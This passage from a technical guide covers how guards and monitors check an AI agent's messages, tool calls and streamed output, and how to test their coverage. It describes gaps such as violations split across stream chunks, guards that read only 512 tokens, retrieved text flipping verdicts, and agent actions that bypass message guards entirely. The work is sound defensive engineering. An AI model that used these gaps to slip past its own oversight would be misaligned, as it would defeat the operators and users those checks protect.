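In the production system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. It costs almost nothing because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores:

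> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In 1,736 hours of testing, people found one high-risk attack, and no attack got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% additional compute.

The refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, or about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a 0.38% increase in refusals for an updated version of its first system. A refusal rate isn't quite a false-positive rate, since some refused exchanges may have been harmful.

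A company that buys access to a model can't read its activations, so it can't build such a probe, but it can still build a cascade from a small guard and a large one. The clinic would also have to test its guard on its own policy, because a classifier trained to recognise weapons questions may miss a link between a name and a diagnosis.

### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and restricts where that data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that can label a whole tool result or each field in it. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES combines the labels of everything the agent's planning model has received and checks each tool call against the combined label.

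The clinic could label its records "name of 48213" and "diagnosis of 48213". Once the model has received both, a rule could block any call that would send data outside the clinic. This rule needs labels rather than verdicts because labels preserve the patient number.

A label such as "internal" would be too coarse, since combining two internal records produces a record that is also labeled "internal". Lists of permitted readers can have the same weakness. If the billing office may read each record separately, it appears on both lists and can read the combination.

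The main drawback is that labels spread too far. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), there is no reliable way yet to tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of all of them. After the agent reads Maria Keller's diagnosis, even its sentence "The clinic opens at nine" would be labeled as medical data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial remedy for untrusted data. The system stores a tool result in a *variable*, which the planning model can pass to another tool without reading the result. The clinic's agent could forward a lab report to a doctor this way, but it couldn't summarise the report without reading it.

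Another option is to divide the work among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that labels spread less when there are more agents, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five agents have 10 possible pairs, and twenty have 190. The study also found that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce how much useful work the labels block. The clinic might let one agent look up names and another look up diagnoses, and check what passes between them.

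### Rules over sequences of tool calls

A rule can also block the second lookup before it happens. *AgentLTL* (2026) notes that existing systems that check calls before they run do little reasoning across steps. *Sapien* (2026) instead lets a company specify which sequences of calls are acceptable. A new call runs only if the history plus that call could still begin an acceptable sequence.

Sapien's rules can save a value from one step and compare it with a value in a later one. The clinic could write a rule that blocks a diagnosis lookup only for a patient whose name the agent has already retrieved. Without the comparison, the rule would have to block every diagnosis lookup after any name lookup, even when the pair is acceptable, such as a₁ and b₂.

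Fixed rules give predictable results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every sequence of calls its system executes complies with the rules, but not that the rules are sensible. The rules can use the outputs of earlier calls but not the output of the call they are checking, so the clinic would still need to check the result in case the diagnosis tool unexpectedly returned a name as well.

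These rules also need reliable information about the history. *MENTOR* (2026) combines rules about the order of calls with limits on their arguments, but it uses an LLM to label requests and tool outputs written in ordinary language, and a wrong label may make a rule produce the wrong result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls trustworthy records of where data came from a prerequisite for this kind of enforcement.

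Private information can also leak gradually through tool calls. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents whose web searches may reveal more together than any one search does alone. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), an attacker guessed users' attributes correctly 18.0% of the time without any tool calls, 24.2% with the calls to one server, and 32.8% with linked calls from four kinds of task. A company could record what each outside service has received and limit the total, but it wouldn't know if two services pooled their data.

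### How extra context changes a guard's verdict

Giving a guard more text can also make it miss violations it would otherwise catch. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the general-purpose models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The extra text came from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which an application finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt.

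The test began with 6,795 harmful questions. For each, She and colleagues retrieved five harmless passages from Wikipedia and asked the guard to judge the question with and without them. They also collected 54,179 replies from eight models, and had the guards judge each reply with and without the passages in the accompanying question. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changed:

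| What the guard judged | Average flip rate | Range across guards | Flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Replies | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

Models that were stable on questions weren't always stable on replies. GPT-oss-20B was among the most stable on questions and the least stable on replies. Llama Guard 4 changed the most verdicts on questions but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies.

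Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changed verdicts, and the guards tested on TraceSafe stayed accurate on long records of agents' steps. Random passages also changed verdicts, though often less than relevant ones. On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Harmless encyclopedia text apparently pushes guards towards "safe", which reduces false positives but makes them miss some harmful questions.

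She and her colleagues tried two remedies. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced flips for several of them, but for four of the five guards judging questions, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors. A separate threshold for text with added documents might recover some missed violations, but the study didn't test that.

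These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because the prompt in an exchange helps explain the reply, while the Wikipedia passages had no bearing on whether a question was harmful. A low flip rate isn't always desirable, because a guard that never changed its verdict when given more context could not detect that the clinic's two records belong together.

### Combining narrow and wide checks

A narrow check, which reads one part at a time, is enough when one part contains the whole violation, as with a password or a planted instruction. A wide check, which reads several parts together, is necessary when the violation depends on how the parts relate. The clinic needs both, so it should check each record as it arrives, then check the records together before the model receives the second one. Before the agent sends an email or answers a patient, the clinic should check that output together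 with the records it was based on.

The wide check shouldn't be able to clear a part that a narrow check blocked. Otherwise, harmless text elsewhere in the message could lead it to approve a part that was rightly blocked. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the second stage can clear an exchange that the first flagged, because both stages evaluate the same exchange.

Blocking a message whenever either check flags it increases false positives. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of messages, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly block about 4%. A team can limit the increase by running the wide check only when a message combines sensitive types of data or is about to leave the company.

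### Matches split across a stream

Streaming causes the same problem when it splits a violation across chunks. If the first twelve digits of a card number arrive in one chunk and the last seven in the next, a filter that checks each chunk separately will miss the number, even though the user sees all of it on screen.

To prevent this, a filter that must catch matches of up to L characters has to hold back the last L − 1 characters it has received. Suppose n characters have arrived. An unfinished match must include character n + 1, so it can't start before character n − L + 2. The filter can release everything before that point, which leaves L − 1 characters to hold. If it held one fewer, it could release the first character of a match before the match's last character arrived.

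For a 19-digit card number, the filter therefore holds back 18 characters. But API7's card detector also accepts 19 digits in five groups separated by spaces or hyphens. The four separators bring the length to 23 characters, so the filter must hold back 22, a delay of only a few words. If the pattern also requires that no digit follows, the filter needs one more character to confirm the match.

Some secrets are much longer, but a filter may not need to hold back their full length. TYPO3, an open-source content management system, can start masking a secret in streamed text once it finds a recognisable beginning and a minimum number of characters after it, so it needs to hold back far fewer than 128 characters.

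Checking overlapping chunks can catch a violation that spans two of them, but part of it may reach the user unless the guard also holds text back. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a guard that checks 200 tokens at a time and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. By default, users receive each chunk before the guard checks it. If an operator reverses that order, the guard still releases all 200 tokens of the first chunk before it checks the second. If a card number starts at token 198, the guard finds it in the second check, but the user already has the first few digits. Holding back the 50 overlapping tokens would prevent this.

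Small chunks without overlap split violations more often. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for checking an agent's streamed reply. If each check read only the new 50 characters, a 19-character number at a random position would cross a boundary 36% of the time. AWS customers should test whether the guard also reads earlier text.

A classifier for abuse or dangerous advice has no maximum match length, so holding back a fixed amount of text can't guarantee that it will catch everything. It also has to judge unfinished text, which may become harmful only later. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token wouldn't stop a harmless reply.

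For such classifiers, the safest choice is *full buffering*, which withholds the whole reply until the check is complete. *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this as the default in OpenAI's guardrails library. The fastest choice is *asynchronous checking*, which shows text immediately and checks it in the background. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as an alternative to AWS's default synchronous mode, which checks each chunk before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, users may see prohibited text before the guard stops the stream, and the guard can't mask personal data.

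Suppose a reply of 3,000 characters arrives at 300 characters a second, and each classifier check takes half a second:

| Method | Delay before the first words | What a user could see of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 10.5 seconds | nothing the guard detects |
| Synchronous checks of 600-character chunks | 2.5 seconds | the beginning, if it crosses a boundary |
| Pattern filter that holds back 18 characters | less than 0.1 seconds | nothing, for matches of up to 19 characters |
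| Asynchronous checking | none | the violation and about 150 characters after it |

A team can combine these methods. Cisco's gateway holds the first 1,024 bytes of a reply by default, then scans again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters. These scans only match patterns, because calling a model for every chunk would take longer and cost more. API7's gateway holds back either the full reply or a moving window of it, depending on the guard. By default, it blocks a reply that exceeds its buffer of 262,144 bytes.

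Asynchronous checking is reasonable for minor problems, such as an answer that strays off topic. It is a poor choice for card numbers or diagnoses, because the application can't take back what a user has already read. Full buffering is the obvious choice for tool calls. A tool can't run until its arguments are complete anyway, so the only added delay is the time the check takes.

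## Testing a part-level policy

Testing a part-level policy requires harmless marker strings to show which parts reach the guard, then examples with known verdicts to measure how often the guard misclassifies the content it receives.

### The marker test

A marker is a made-up string that appears nowhere else in the traffic, such as `MARKERQA`. The auditor gives the guard a temporary rule for markers, plants a different marker in every place that can carry content, and checks what arrives at the other end. Markers work best when they contain only letters, because JSON never escapes letters.

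The basic test grid has eight part types: system prompt, text, document, image, tool definition, tool call, tool result and reasoning. Each can travel to the model or from it, with streaming on or off, which makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 cells. Requests, like responses, need testing with streaming on and off because a gateway may handle streamed requests with different code.

A real model won't reliably repeat a marker, so the auditor should replace the model with a stub, a small program that returns prepared responses and records everything it receives. Stubs can also replace the tools. In the streamed cells, the stub should split some markers across two chunks.

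The guard also has to be running. Cisco's gateway guard is off by default, and once an operator turns it on, it records verdicts without enforcing them until the operator changes the mode. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks, starts each run with an action that the policy must deny. The test continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this step, a guard that hadn't finished starting would seem to have gaps in its coverage.

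For each cell, the auditor compares the guard's log with what the receiver got:

| Guard's log | What the receiver got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| match | placeholder, or nothing | redacted or blocked |
| match | the marker | seen, but a fault if the policy required redaction |
| no match | the marker | missed |
| no match | nothing | lost, so other software removed or rejected it |

It helps to fill in the expected results first. The table below does this for an Amazon Bedrock guardrail that runs through the LiteLLM gateway, before and after the model call, with the default settings in LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*:

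| Part type | To the model | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | seen | not applicable |
| Text | seen | seen |
| Document | text seen, PDF refused | not stated |
| Image | small PNG or JPEG sent to the guardrail, other formats refused | not stated |
| Tool definition | missed | not applicable |
| Tool call | missed | missed |
| Tool result | seen | not stated |
| Reasoning | not stated | not stated |

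The predictions are the same with streaming on and off because LiteLLM withholds a streamed response until the guardrail has checked it. The documentation implies a miss in six of the 32 cells and doesn't specify the result for ten. Since version 1.112.0, two settings extend the guardrail's checks to tool calls and the descriptions in tool definitions. With them on, a masking rule blocks a tool call instead of rewriting it, so the expected result for that cell is "blocked".

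Every run needs new markers and a new session. LiteLLM has an optional setting that skips text it has already scanned in a session, so a repeated marker could look like a miss.

A marker shows only that text reached the guard, and a guard model may not process all the text it receives. Many small detectors for planted instructions read at most 512 tokens and drop the rest. To test for this, the auditor should put an obvious violation at the end of a long document and check whether the guard still blocks it.

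### Fields that filters often miss

The grid covers types, but a guard that reads one field of a tool result may skip the next. This test version of the customer record puts markers in awkward places:

```json
{ "toolResult": {
    "toolUseId": "call_01",
    "content": [
      { "text": "" },
      { "json": {
          "name": "MARKERQA",
          "contacts": [ { "email": "MARKERQB" } ],
          "MARKERQC": "yes",
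          "phone": 7300000001,
          "manager": null } },
      { "text": "MARKERQD" } ] } }
```

The guard should find `MARKERQB` inside the list, `MARKERQC` in a field name, and the phone number that serves as a numeric marker. The empty text block and the `null` value shouldn't cause an error or stop the guard from reading `MARKERQD` at the end. The auditor should also increase the nesting until the guard fails and record what happens. LiteLLM rejects documents nested more than three levels deep, which is safe but could surprise a team with more deeply nested files.

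An unknown part type needs its own test run, because a guard that fails closed would withhold the whole result and hide the outcomes for the other parts. The auditor can invent a type, such as `"hologram"`, and send it to the guard with the stub model behind it. The guard should do whatever the policy specifies for unreadable content and raise an alert. If the marker reaches the model with no log entry, the next type that a provider adds will probably get through too.

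Multiplying the results by the amount of traffic in each part gives the coverage ratio for the real system.

### What a run without misses proves

Extraction code normally either reads a field or doesn't, so one marker per field is enough to test it. Classifiers and guards need multiple trials, because a classifier's result varies with the wording and a guard may time out under load.

If a guard misses a share *p* of violations, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

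> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a miss | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% |

A team that wants to show a miss rate below 1% needs about 300 trials without a miss for each part type. A single miss in n trials raises the upper bound on the miss rate to roughly 4.7/n.

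Kaur warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 30 templates, ten variations each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported figure with a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly.

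Counting the wrong unit can make a result look better than it is. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which presents a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false admissions among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Counting the 54 finer-grained observations from the same test would have lowered that limit to 5.4%, but the study used that count only as a description.

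The bound also applies only to the kind of content tested. For example, a test with 300 instructions planted in English emails gives little evidence of how well the policy handles instructions in German invoices.

### False positives over a whole task

Finer checks give a guard more chances to interrupt legitimate work. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable parts and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-part task is interrupted is:

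> 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

To interrupt fewer than 5% of such tasks, each check could wrongly block at most 0.17% of acceptable parts. By the 3/n rule, showing that a guard is this accurate would require testing it on about 1,750 acceptable parts without a false positive.

Errors are rarely independent. A guard that misreads one confirmation message from a tool will misread the next one too. *StepGuard*'s analysis of its own errors found that 43.6% of the false positives were harmless uses of sensitive tools, so false positives collect in the tasks that need those tools. With the same 2% error rate, the share of interrupted tasks depends heavily on this clustering:

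| How the errors fall | 30-part tasks interrupted |
|---|---|
| Independently | 45% |
| With a correlation of 0.1 within each task (beta-binomial) | 24% |
| On every part of a few tasks | 2% |

Clustering lowers the number of interrupted tasks but makes the same tasks fail every time. If the guard always flagged refund confirmations, most of the support agent's customers would notice no problem, but none could get a refund.

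In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured both rates for 15 detectors of planted instructions. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, without a model or an attack. This produced 339 harmless tool outputs, about 3.5 per task. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, if errors were independent | Tasks blocked, measured |
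|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 54% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 29% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

The third column applies the formula above to the average task. Its values are too high when some tasks have many more outputs than others, so correlation explains only part of the gap. Even so, three detectors with nearly the same error rate blocked between 54% and 69% of tasks, which is a good reason to measure interrupted tasks directly. A company can do this by replaying completed tasks from its logs.

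### A threshold and an error report for each part type

ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. If a company tested it on 9,700 web pages and 300 AgentDojo outputs, the combined false-positive rate would be about 1.4%. That would look acceptable even though the detector was unusable on tool results.

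Recall varies as much. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of planted instructions on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembles tool output, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench.

A guard's miss rate can also depend on where it runs, so a team can't use a single score to decide where to put it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guards on agents that control a simulated household robot. Against one method of attack, a guard called EMBGuard missed 65% of unsafe tasks when it read the user's instruction and 35% when it read the agent's plan. Against another, it missed 8% from the instruction and 40% from the plan.

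Setting a threshold for one part type takes four steps:

1. Collect acceptable parts of that type from the company's own traffic, in the exact format the guard will receive.
2. Run the guard on them and record its scores.
3. Choose the threshold that flags no more than the target share, such as 0.17%.
4. Measure false positives and recall on new examples. Liu set and tested each threshold on the same harmless outputs, which favours the detectors.

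Not every product allows separate settings for each type of message part. According to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, a Bedrock guardrail can have different filter levels for prompts and responses. With only those two settings, a team that wants separate levels for documents and tool results needs several guardrails.

The names of the levels can also be misleading. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of HIGH blocks content even when the guardrail has low confidence that it is harmful. In Foundry, High flags only the most severe content, although Microsoft labels it "most restrictive". Testing a level with one mild and one severe example will show what it does.

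Bedrock's detect mode reports matches without acting on them, so a team can count false positives on live traffic. To count misses as well, reviewers should read a sample of the parts that the guardrail did not flag.

The error report should have one row per part type, with these columns:

| Column | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Guard version, input format and threshold | a change in any of them makes the row out of date |
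| Acceptable parts tested and wrongly blocked | shows the false-positive rate and how certain it is |
| Violating parts tested and missed | shows recall, with an upper bound on misses |
| Unit of counting | parts, messages and tasks give different rates |
| Tasks replayed and interrupted | shows the effect on users |

Exact counts are more useful than percentages. Kaur cites a safety test in which Anthropic reported harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a harmful one.

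### Delay

Each check also adds a delay, which Microsoft estimates at about 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point in Foundry. The actual delay depends on the length of the content and the number of active controls.

For the 30-part task, running 30 checks one after another would add 1.5 to 3 seconds. Running them all in parallel would add only 50 to 100 milliseconds, but the guard can't do that because a tool result doesn't exist until after its call. If the parts came in ten batches of three and the guard checked each batch in parallel, the delay would be 0.5 to 1 second.

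Guards that use larger models are slower. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* gives about 500 milliseconds per request for a check with Llama Guard 3 8B. In Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, a demonstration of Datadog's AI Guard, six checks for one user request took 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each, or more than 10 seconds in total.

| Guard | One check | 30 checks in a row | Ten batches of three |
|---|---|---|---|
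| Microsoft Foundry | 0.05–0.1 s | 1.5–3 s | 0.5–1 s |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare | 0.5 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| Datadog AI Guard | 1.5–2.2 s | 44–65 s | 15–22 s |

These figures show that a design with 30 checks is practical with a fast classifier but causes long delays with a slow one. They don't rank the products fairly, because Microsoft and Cloudflare give rough estimates, while Matsuzaki timed a single demonstration in which most checks read the whole conversation. A team should time its own guard with long parts and heavy traffic, because an average doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are.

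It can also be hard to tell from the settings how many calls a check will make. LiteLLM's option for scanning tool descriptions calls Bedrock once for each tool that has a description. An agent with 20 such tools and ten model requests per task would make 200 extra calls per task, most of them to check text that hasn't changed. Comparing the definitions with an approved copy takes much less computation.

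### When to repeat the tests

Microsoft advises teams to repeat their measurements after every change to a guardrail. Changes elsewhere in the system can alter coverage just as much:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New part type or field | its marker cells, then its threshold and error report |
| New model | all cells from the model; false positives on tool calls and final text; interrupted tasks |
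| New gateway, version or setting | the whole grid, and the delay |
| New tool | markers in every argument and result field; false positives on its normal output |
| New guard or policy | thresholds, error reports and delay |

If a new model writes shell commands where the old one made ordinary tool calls, a paired test like ToolRosetta's will show whether the guard's verdicts change. New tools need their own markers because some guards check only the tools on a list. Cisco's gateway, for example, inspects results only from tools that the operator has marked as sensitive.

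Between full runs, a daily job can send a few markers through the production route. It should use a test account, because assigning a guardrail to a live agent in Foundry changes the agent's behaviour immediately.

### Actions that never appear as messages

A perfect score on the grid covers only content in messages. Some agent actions take effect without appearing as a tool call, so a guard that reads messages cannot check them.

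Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure this gap. It runs a fixed set of 15 actions through a real agent program, using prepared instructions in place of a model so that every run is the same. A sensor in the operating system records what happened. The tool then matches this record with the control's log and classifies each action as *checked*, if the control evaluated it; *bypassed*, if it took effect without evaluation; or *prevented*, if something outside the policy stopped it.

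One arrangement combined a gateway with the agent program's own permission checks. It checked all seven tool calls in the set, but the other eight actions bypassed both controls. A control inside the operating system checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Adding this control to the first arrangement should therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination.

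The numbers depend on which actions were chosen, and those actions used only four of the 15 routes that Toyoda and colleagues identified. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, which may have been wrong. The operating system's record doesn't include the content of a message, so it couldn't show whether an email contained a patient's diagnosis.

A company can make a simpler comparison with logs it already has. For the support agent, every customer lookup in the database's log should match a decision in the guard's log. A lookup without a match did not go through the guard.
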